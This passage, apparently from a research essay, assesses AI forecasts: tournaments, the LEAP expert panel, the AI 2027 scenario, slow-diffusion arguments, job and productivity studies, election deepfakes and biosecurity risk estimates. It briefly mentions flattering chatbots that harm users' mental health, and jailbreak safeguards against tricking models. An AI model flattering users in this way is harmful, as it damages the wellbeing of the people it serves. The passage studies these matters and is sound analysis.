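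Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individuals. There was weak evidence that the medians beat a forecast of "no change" and no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes research on about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events occurred, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Good average calibration is therefore not enough to justify relying on a crowd for the events that most worry a security planner. A crowd can also consist of AI programs. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no statistically significant difference between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting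 programs.

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run views deserve more weight. Experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about long-term risk, with the median expert giving human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster 1%. But the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and views on long-term risk were all close to zero.

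The test may have settled little because the participants most and least worried about AI had made surprisingly similar predictions for 45 short-run indicators. If two people predict the same events for 2024, those events cannot show which of them is right about 2100. The result is therefore no reason to dismiss the worried participants as bad forecasters or to trust them because they know the field.

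The experts were also a select group, so their median should not be treated as the opinion of AI researchers in general. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI catastrophe is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts dropped out more often (51%, against 19% of the superforecasters), and one commenter suggests that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

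The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so it may distinguish the two groups' accuracy better than the early questions did.

### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

In 2019, for an earlier tournament, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), written when 69 of the questions had clear answers, found that this crowd had also underestimated benchmark scores, but had overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications. About 70% of the final predictions were better than a maximally uncertain guess. However, the average score was 0.70, much lower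 than the 2.17 on Metaculus's other numerical questions, on a logarithmic scale where higher is better.

A different crowd later got the benchmark scores roughly right. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected predictions for the end of the year from 421 people, mostly its own followers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the respondents as fairly junior and unusually convinced that AI would advance fast.

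| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Some of this accuracy came from late information. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%. The organisers had time to add these figures to the survey, so forecasters who answered late had much less of the year's progress left to predict.

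The largest error was 20 percentage points, on Cybench, a hacking test. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend. Others had reasoned that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would attract scrutiny. A planner who relied on the forecast would have mistaken this second group's prediction about what companies would disclose for a prediction about what AI could do.

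SWE-bench was the only benchmark where forecasters predicted scores that were too high, and Epoch AI was puzzled that scores had stopped near 81%. OpenAI's later audit may explain this. It found faulty tests affecting about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which would leave roughly 84% that a correct solution could reliably pass. This limit is approximate because leaked answers can push scores above it. The forecasters' error may therefore have come from overlooking flaws in the benchmark rather than from misjudging the models.

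Survey respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the other respondents, but they were no more accurate overall. The others did slightly better, by a margin too small to be meaningful.

The group's forecasts were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Three questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the average Brier score was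 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. These ratings are the company's own judgements, and several respondents had tried to guess OpenAI's incentives as well as its models' abilities.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a second project, whose predictions it can score much sooner than the tournament's. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys, known as LEAP, that track what experts and the public believe about AI and why. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Some of its predictions already have full or partial outcomes.

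| Question | Asked | Median expert | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | Nov–Dec 2025 | 14% | At least 33% |
| Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Apr–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Year when that horizon reaches 8 hours | Apr–May 2026 | 2030 | Open |
| Year when the US, UK or EU restricts a model's first release on safety grounds | May–June 2026 | 2030 | Open, with a near miss in June |
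| An AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | May–June 2026 | 62% | Open |

LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert surveyed expected the best score to reach 33% only by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* takes this as a sign that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

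A reader's comment beneath that post makes the jump look smaller. The hard set had only 15 problems. When the panel made its forecasts, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the experts' forecast for 2026 was too low by about three problems. On a test this small, one moderately better model could produce a result "four years early".

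When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. If it doubled every 207 days, the rate METR first estimated for the 50% horizon, it would reach 3.5 hours by the end of the year. The median superforecaster predicted exactly that, and the experts were close. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the predicted growth had already occurred with over seven months left in the year.

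The experts' longer forecast is harder to explain. At the same 207-day doubling time, the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to 8 hours by September 2027, but the median expert predicted 2030 and the superforecasters predicted 2028. Either the experts expected the trend to slow sharply soon after the end of the year, or they answered the two questions without comparing them. Planners who use such a panel should check whether its short-range and long-range answers are consistent.

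In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panel members who had rated AI's likely impact by 2040 nine months earlier rated it again, on a ten-level scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between the groups by about half. Months of paid argument in the 2022 tournament had not brought the two groups closer in this way, so events may persuade forecasters more than other forecasters do.

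The question about government restrictions shows how a forecast can miss what a planner wanted to know. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict a model's initial public release by 2028, and 50% by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. The question is still unresolved, but someone planning for government intervention would have learned more from the suspension than from how the question was scored.

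That survey also asked when a major AI-driven harm would occur, assuming one did. The experts gave even odds that it would come by 2035. Multiplying this by their 62% estimate for 2050 gives a chance of roughly 31% by 2035, though combining medians from two questions is only approximate. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure.

The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, was about benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert predicts 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. The world will follow only one path, so most conditional forecasts like these will never be scored. One prediction that can be tested soon is that American chatbot users would,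 on average, want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026.

### How wording moves dates

A mistake in LEAP's reports shows why a question's exact wording matters. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked experts to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of events.

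These are different quantities, as the blogger titotal shows in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of her colleagues to call it rapid anyway. She should answer 20% for rapid progress, even though she gives it no chance. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*, but maintained that the main findings stood. It had chosen the indirect question because the answers could be scored. Titotal recommends asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions that can be scored.

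LEAP dates AGI in a similar way. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, expects the agreement in 2050. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A forecaster who expects such a system in 2040 could still answer 2045 if she thinks the other panel members will be slow to agree that it exists.

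The best-known evidence on wording comes from surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. These surveys produced the dates of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A year earlier, the dates had been 2060 and 2164. Sarma and colleagues treat these revisions as part of a real shift towards earlier dates, because prediction markets and models based on computing power moved the same way.

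That seems right, but the first date moved by 13 years between surveys, about as much as a change of wording alone can produce. Comparing two surveys with different wording could therefore suggest a revision when nobody has changed their mind, or hide a real one. Results can also depend on who responds, even when the wording is identical. The AI Digest survey used nearly the same definition as the question that produced the 2047 date, and half of its respondents expected such machines by 2030.

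Metaculus avoids some of these problems because its questions stay the same for years and users can revise their forecasts at any time. Sarma and colleagues report that its forecasts for AGI went from about 50 years away to about five as of 2025, even where the criteria include robotics. In July 2026, Metaculus listed October 2032 for the "first general AI system", the more demanding of its two AGI questions. If "five years" meant about 2030, the forecast had moved about two years later while AI was beating forecasts on benchmarks.

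The two facts are compatible because a question that requires several abilities together resolves only when the last of them arrives. Forecasters can raise their expectations for software and still push the date back because of robotics. A later AGI date on Metaculus is therefore no reason to worry less about AI-assisted hacking.

### Stories with dates

Some of the most influential predictions about AI are narratives. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of the following five years. Writing before ChatGPT, he anticipated the spread of chatbots, models that reason in written steps, and the use of more computing power when a model answers. He got some of the timing wrong. In the story, AI matches human experts at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta announced human-level play in 2022.

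This is an impressive record for a story, but it is hard to say how impressive. Kokotajlo gave no probabilities for the individual events, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. If a narrative contains 20 independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all come true is about 1%, so it would be unfair to reject the story because some details failed. Counting the share that came true is fairer, but it gives easy predictions as much weight as surprising ones. Readers also remember this scenario because it did well, and there is no list of the forgotten ones from 2021 to compare it with.

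Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, and their abilities increase rapidly as a result. Epoch AI notes that co-author Eli Lifland at one point had a median date for AGI of around 2031, though many readers took the title as a prediction. His estimate was consistent with helping to write the scenario, because a plausible path can reach AGI earlier than its author's median date.

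The AI Futures Project compared the scenario with events and estimated that real progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Its later estimate was about 75%. In the scenario, AI systems overtake the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would take about 35 months and happen around March 2028, only a year later than in the scenario. At 75%, it would take about 31 months and happen around November 2027.

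This calculation assumes a constant pace, but the scenario's central claim is that automated research will make progress accelerate. Events in 2025 and early 2026 mostly test the ordinary growth that comes before the acceleration, so the scenario's grade for those months, whether high or low, is only weak evidence about whether the acceleration will happen.

Outside critics have concentrated on the model behind the dates. Titotal objected in 2025 to one version in which each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $d$ months, the total time for all later ones has a limit:

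$$d + 0.9d + 0.81d + \dots = \frac{d}{1 - 0.9} = 10d$$

With a first doubling of six months, the horizon becomes infinite within five years, whether AI systems start at one hour or one minute. The result therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and little on the measurements. A possible defence of that shape is that people have no obvious maximum task length, so a system that matched them would have no finite horizon either, and the curve must eventually bend upwards. The dispute is then about whether it has begun to bend, and METR's data fit several curves about equally well.

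Another weakness is that the authors graded their own predictions. They chose which statements to mark and how to interpret the vague ones, and their single figure for "pace" depends on how they combined measures that moved at different speeds. Even if they graded in good faith, as the unflattering 65% suggests, an outside marker could have reached a different number from the same events. The AI Digest survey was less exposed to this problem because its organisers wrote the questions before the year's results came in and published their reasoning for each answer, although the AI Futures Project also helped write its analysis.

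## Predicting effects on work, productivity and public life

Kokotajlo's 2021 story was much better at predicting technology than society. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They say his predictions about social effects were wrong overall, even about the direction of those effects, and Kokotajlo conceded this in a podcast discussion with one of them.

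While a test score depends on the model and the test, the effect of AI on jobs or elections also depends on whether organisations adopt it, what else they have to buy or reorganise to benefit from it, what regulators allow, and how people respond. Any of these can delay the effect or change what kind it is. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most observers were surprised by the popularity of AI companions and by the mental health problems that flattering chatbots can cause, while the AI manipulation of elections that many people had expected did not materialise.

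### The argument for slow diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the two published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the best-known argument that AI's effects will arrive slowly. They compare AI to electricity in importance, but expect its economic effects to take decades. They divide the path to those effects into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns it into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of use, often after firms, social norms and laws have changed. A better model directly speeds up only the first stage.

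Safety concerns slow the later stages wherever mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis.

Reorganisation takes time even where nobody's safety is at stake. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Firms pay for such changes before they benefit from them, so measured productivity can stall while a technology spreads.

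The number of people who use a technology doesn't show how much each of them uses it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite for these figures estimated a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that each of those hours became about 25% more productive.

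They also expect benchmarks to overstate AI's effects. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which tests knowledge of the law more than the ability to practice it. Preparing a legal filing is hard to score automatically because it has no single correct answer, but automating that work would change the profession far more than automating exam questions.

The argument is difficult to check as a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor give no probabilities. They expect 2027 to look much like 2025 and decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because people's choices could lead to very different futures. They acknowledge that the whole thesis might be wrong, particularly if AI systems learn to improve themselves. But if they are right, large gains in what AI can do should lead to much smaller gains in what organisations produce, and this can be tested now.

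### The reply from adoption and revenue

People who expect fast diffusion point out that AI is already spreading quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people in the United States said in May 2026 that they used it.

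Revenue is better evidence than user numbers, because customers are less likely to keep paying for something they rarely use. In 2025 the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was nearly twice what the AI Digest's respondents had predicted. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

Narayanan and Kapoor had answered an earlier version of this argument by saying that making a product available is not the same as diffusion. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, but growth slowed sharply once the curious had tried it, and the next 100 million took about a year. These examples date from 2025 or earlier, and the revenue since then is harder to dismiss.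 But revenue measures what customers spend on AI, and they may be spending in the hope of gains they have not yet seen.

Surveys of firms show slower growth. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. The share will reach 50% in another four years and eight months if it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, or in under three years if it keeps growing by the same proportion every eight months. Neither calculation predicts how much each firm will use AI or whether it will benefit.

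The deeper disagreement is about whether past technologies are a good guide to AI's effects. Sarma and colleagues describe the view that highly capable systems could remove the usual barriers to adoption themselves, by learning an organisation's practices on the job and solving their own deployment problems, whereas people had to redesign factories around the electric motor. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many barriers lie outside the technology, such as liability law and the need to test new drugs on people. Current adoption figures cannot settle the disagreement, because they describe systems that still need a lot of human help.

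### Two predictions about jobs

In September 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated in *The Future of Employment* that "about 47 percent of total US employment is at risk" from computerisation. With other researchers, they judged by hand whether 70 occupations could be automated, and then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702. The 47 percent were jobs at high risk, meaning that computers could potentially do the work within "perhaps a decade or two". Frey and Osborne did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear.

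Many readers nevertheless took the figure as a forecast of mass unemployment. That forecast was wrong, since more Americans had jobs a decade later than in 2013. The paper's own claim is much harder to assess, because nobody had specified how to tell whether an occupation had become automatable. Its ranking of occupations has the same problem. Frey and Osborne gave application software developers only about a 4% chance of being automatable, and programming is now among the things AI does best. Their estimate looks badly wrong if "automatable" means that AI can write code, but not if it means that AI can replace software developers.

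Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, made a bolder prediction at a Toronto conference in 2016. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because, as Inside Story quotes him, it was "completely obvious within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". He added that it might take ten years.

Ten years later, radiologists are in greater demand than ever. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in Fortune that their average US salary was $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff has grown 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that jobs in the field will grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. In CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*,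 radiologists attribute the demand to an ageing population and greater use of imaging in diagnosis.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, suggests judging Hinton's prediction separately from his advice. The prediction was that AI would read images better than people, and employment figures cannot show whether it does. The advice also assumed that better image reading would reduce the need for radiologists, and that assumption clearly failed. The Decoder reports that Hinton has since said he focused too narrowly on image analysis and overestimated the speed of change, though he still thinks he was right about the general direction.

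An American doctor trains for about five years after medical school to become a radiologist. Following the advice in 2016 would therefore have cut off the supply of new radiologists from about 2021, while demand was growing.

### Timing developers with and without AI

Employment figures do not show whether AI makes each worker more productive. METR tested this directly in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's 16 programmers, who worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and contribute to. They had contributed to these projects for five years on average.

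The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their working time. Defining the tasks beforehand mattered because AI can increase the lines of code or the number of completed tasks without increasing the work done, for instance if developers split one job into several.

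Specialists in economics and machine learning also made predictions about the result. The table compares their forecasts with what METR measured then and in a later study. The last column applies each percentage to a task that takes an hour without AI.

| Estimate of AI's effect | Change in time | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
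| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | 71 minutes |
| Measured from August 2025, original developers | −18% | 49 minutes |
| Measured from August 2025, new developers | −4% | 58 minutes |

In the early 2025 result, AI slowed the developers down, though the confidence interval was wide, from 2% to 39% more time. After finishing the work, they still thought AI had sped them up, and their estimate was off by 39 percentage points. A planner should therefore be cautious about any claim that rests on users' own impressions of how much AI helps them, including claims about hackers or laboratory workers.

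The developers in the trial were unusual in that they knew their code extremely well and worked on projects with strict standards, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not show that AI was useless in other settings, or that later models would not help in this one.

In a follow-up, METR (2026) recruited 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Both groups were faster with AI, but both confidence intervals included zero. The intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

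METR considers even these results unreliable because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. One avoided submitting jobs that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. The study therefore missed many of the cases in which AI helps most, so METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse. In its February 2026 progress report, METR concludes that newer models "cause material acceleration", but the trial does not reliably measure how much.

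The specialists' forecasts were badly wrong for the tools of early 2025. They may have been less wrong about how the tools would develop, since the original developers' later result is close to what those developers had predicted. A planner who took the first trial as proof that AI does not help programmers would have been out of date within a year.

When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. AI makes some tasks so quick that people do work they would otherwise have skipped. For example, building an interactive dashboard for a minor dataset is much faster with AI, but the dashboard adds little value to the project.

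Even the lower figures are doubtful. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who know how wrong people can be about their own gains, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could examine public work from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

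### More code than software

Data from actual projects show a similar gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. According to MIT Sloan's summary of their research (September 2026), AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) reports an even larger increase in lines of code, about eightfold. Forecasts of AI's effect on software would therefore differ greatly depending on which measure they used.

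Narayanan and Kapoor explain the gap by dividing the work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something the team can answer for. AI has mostly sped up the writing. If writing code takes a share $f$ of a developer's time and AI reduces that time to zero, output can rise by at most a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

A 2019 paper found estimates of the share of working time spent writing code that ranged from 9% to 61%. If writing code took no time, output would rise by 10% at the low end and 156% at the high end. We would expect a 30% rise if writing code had taken 23% of the time.

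This is good evidence that other work limits output today, and it supports the testable part of their thesis. It is weaker evidence for their further claim that better AI will never remove those limits. They argue that people will still decide what to build because the decisions worth making keep getting harder, and that law and custom can keep people accountable for the result. But a company under pressure might accept software that nobody has fully checked.

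Productivity gains are also hard to find in figures for the whole economy. In Fortune (2026), Stephen Brown of Capital Economics infers that AI is contributing a lot to productivity because output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. But output per worker can also rise when firms cut surplus staff. Brown attributes the earlier job cuts to overhiring in the pandemic, but thinks this no longer explains cuts in a booming industry. Stanford HAI calls the evidence for the whole economy "early and mixed", although gains on narrow tasks are measurable.

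### The dispute over young workers

If AI is replacing workers, the effect should appear early among people starting their careers, because firms can stop hiring more easily than they can dismiss experienced staff. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale University had found no discernible disruption in the US labour market as a whole. Both findings can be right, because young workers in these occupations are a small group. The title of the 2026 study begins "No Widespread Displacement".

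It is harder to tell whether AI caused the gap. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, which could also have led them to take on fewer beginners. In the first version of their study, in 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firms, which rules out shocks that affect a whole firm equally but not one that falls mainly on junior programmers. The AI explanation would be more convincing if the gap widened first at firms that adopted AI early, and persisted when interest rates fell and hiring recovered.

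Federal Reserve economists cited by Narayanan and Kapoor find that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. The economists' data leave out the self-employed, so part of the slowdown may reflect engineers starting their own businesses.

Layoff announcements are a poor way to detect such an effect. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that file notice of mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies might prefer not to tick the box, and even accurate filings would miss the jobs that firms never advertised.

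### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024, before elections in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the "most severe global risk anticipated over the next two years". It highlighted AI-generated content and warned that false information might undermine the legitimacy of newly elected governments. Many commentators went further and expected deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos of real people) to flood the campaigns.

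Researchers later found far fewer than that. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, identified 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. It found no evidence that they changed a result. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections that the magazine Wired collected. About half were not meant to deceive, and people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The marginal risk, meaning the risk AI added beyond that of existing tools, was therefore small in these cases.

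These counts are incomplete, because nobody can count fakes that circulate in private messages or go unrecognised, and Meta has an interest in a low figure. The number of fakes is also a poor measure of their effect, because one convincing recording at the right moment could matter more than hundreds of crude images. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary, though he still won it.

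The counts are still enough to reject the prediction of a flood in 2024. The World Economic Forum's own warning is harder to judge, because it covered every kind of false information and described what might happen. Planners can learn little from either finding about later elections, when the tools will be better.

### When a prediction changes its own outcome

A prediction is reflexive if people's response to it affects whether it comes true. The warnings about deepfakes may have helped prevent some of the harm they predicted. In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that unsolicited automated calls with AI-generated voices were illegal, and it later fined the political consultant behind the New Hampshire call $6 million. The same month, 20 technology companies promised to act against deceptive election content. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000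 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the US vote.

A prediction can also hasten what it predicts, because managers who believe AI will replace workers may cut jobs whether or not it can do the work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, compared with 2% who had made them because of AI already in use. Some of these executives may have wanted to make cuts anyway, since 59% of US hiring managers in another survey admitted to emphasising AI because it sounds better than financial trouble. Sarma and colleagues similarly note that the companies spending the most on AI often make the boldest forecasts about it, so their spending is not independent evidence that the forecasts are right.

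A failed warning is therefore not proof of bad judgement, because a precaution may have prevented the harm, but anyone whose warning fails can claim this. To support the claim, they need evidence that the precaution was in place in time and could have blocked the expected route. There should also be signs that it stopped actual attempts. The harm should have been worse in comparable places without the precaution, or have increased after it was removed. If nobody tried to cause the harm, or if unprotected places were just as safe, the warning was probably a false alarm.

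The evidence mostly suggests that the alarm about deepfake images was false. People asked OpenAI's tools for pictures of the candidates and were refused, but many of the requests were probably jokes. Anyone determined to make a deceptive image could use a less restricted tool, such as xAI's Grok, which produced images of politicians with few limits from August 2024. If other companies' refusals had been the main protection, deceptive images from such tools should have caused serious trouble, but the counts show little sign of it. Prevention is more plausible for automated calls, because the New Hampshire case was a real attempt and the ruling and the fine gave imitators a reason to stop. A comparison with countries that had no such rules would be a better test.

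Hinton's prediction cannot be defended by saying that radiology survived because people responded to his warning. Hospitals kept training radiologists, and in 2025 American programmes offered a record number of places.

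## Security predictions tested in biology, cyberattack and autonomous agents

Researchers could check predictions about jobs and elections against employment figures and counts of deepfakes, but the worst security harms are too rare to check this way. To assess forecasts of a man-made epidemic, researchers test the steps that would lead to one, such as whether an AI model knows the relevant biology and whether it helps an untrained person in a laboratory. Cyberattacks are common enough to count, but investigators can rarely tell how much AI contributed to them.

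### The risk of a man-made epidemic

The worry that chatbots could help people make biological weapons became prominent in 2023. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) argued that the consequences of failure in this field were too severe to take chances, and urged developers to leave the most dangerous publications out of their training data. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024) objected that the scientific evidence did not support the popular concerns, given the studies and models available at the time. The two positions are compatible, since the first is mainly about how bad the harm would be and the second is about whether anyone had shown that AI makes it more likely.

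In a 2025 study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do. The figures below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

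| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

An annual risk of 1.5% rather than 0.3% means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. But it would be very hard to learn from events which figure is right. A decade without such an epidemic has a 97% chance if the annual risk is 0.3% and an 86% chance if it is 1.5%, so ten quiet years would hardly favour the lower estimate.

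The estimates also look imprecise when compared with one another. Enabling half of all untrained people to make a virus is a much greater achievement than passing a test about experiments that go wrong, yet the experts associated it with slightly less risk (1.25% rather than 1.5%). The gap is small enough to be noise, so a planner should not treat the two figures as precise measurements of different dangers.

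The 0.4% figure is for the 1.25% scenario with safeguards added, so in the median expert's view the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. They included measures to stop users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, and a law requiring companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. The scenario also required the most advanced models to be proprietary, so that nobody could download them and remove the protections. Planners can't count on this reduction while capable models can still be downloaded.

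The experts' forecast of AI's abilities proved wrong almost immediately. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to match the top team on the test until after 2030. The institute checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team by April 2025. The same model beat 94% of individual virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

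When the Forecasting Research Institute later asked a different group about a similar outbreak in 2028, the median answer was again 0.3%, even though the condition attached to the 1.5% figure had been met. The second definition was slightly broader, because it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, so if anything it should have produced a higher number.

One explanation is that the first group took an early pass as a sign that AI in general was advancing faster than they had thought. The second group may have concluded that passing the test was easier than working in a laboratory. A conditional forecast can mislead in this way because people imagine the condition coming true alongside many other changes, when it may happen without them.

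### Novices in a laboratory

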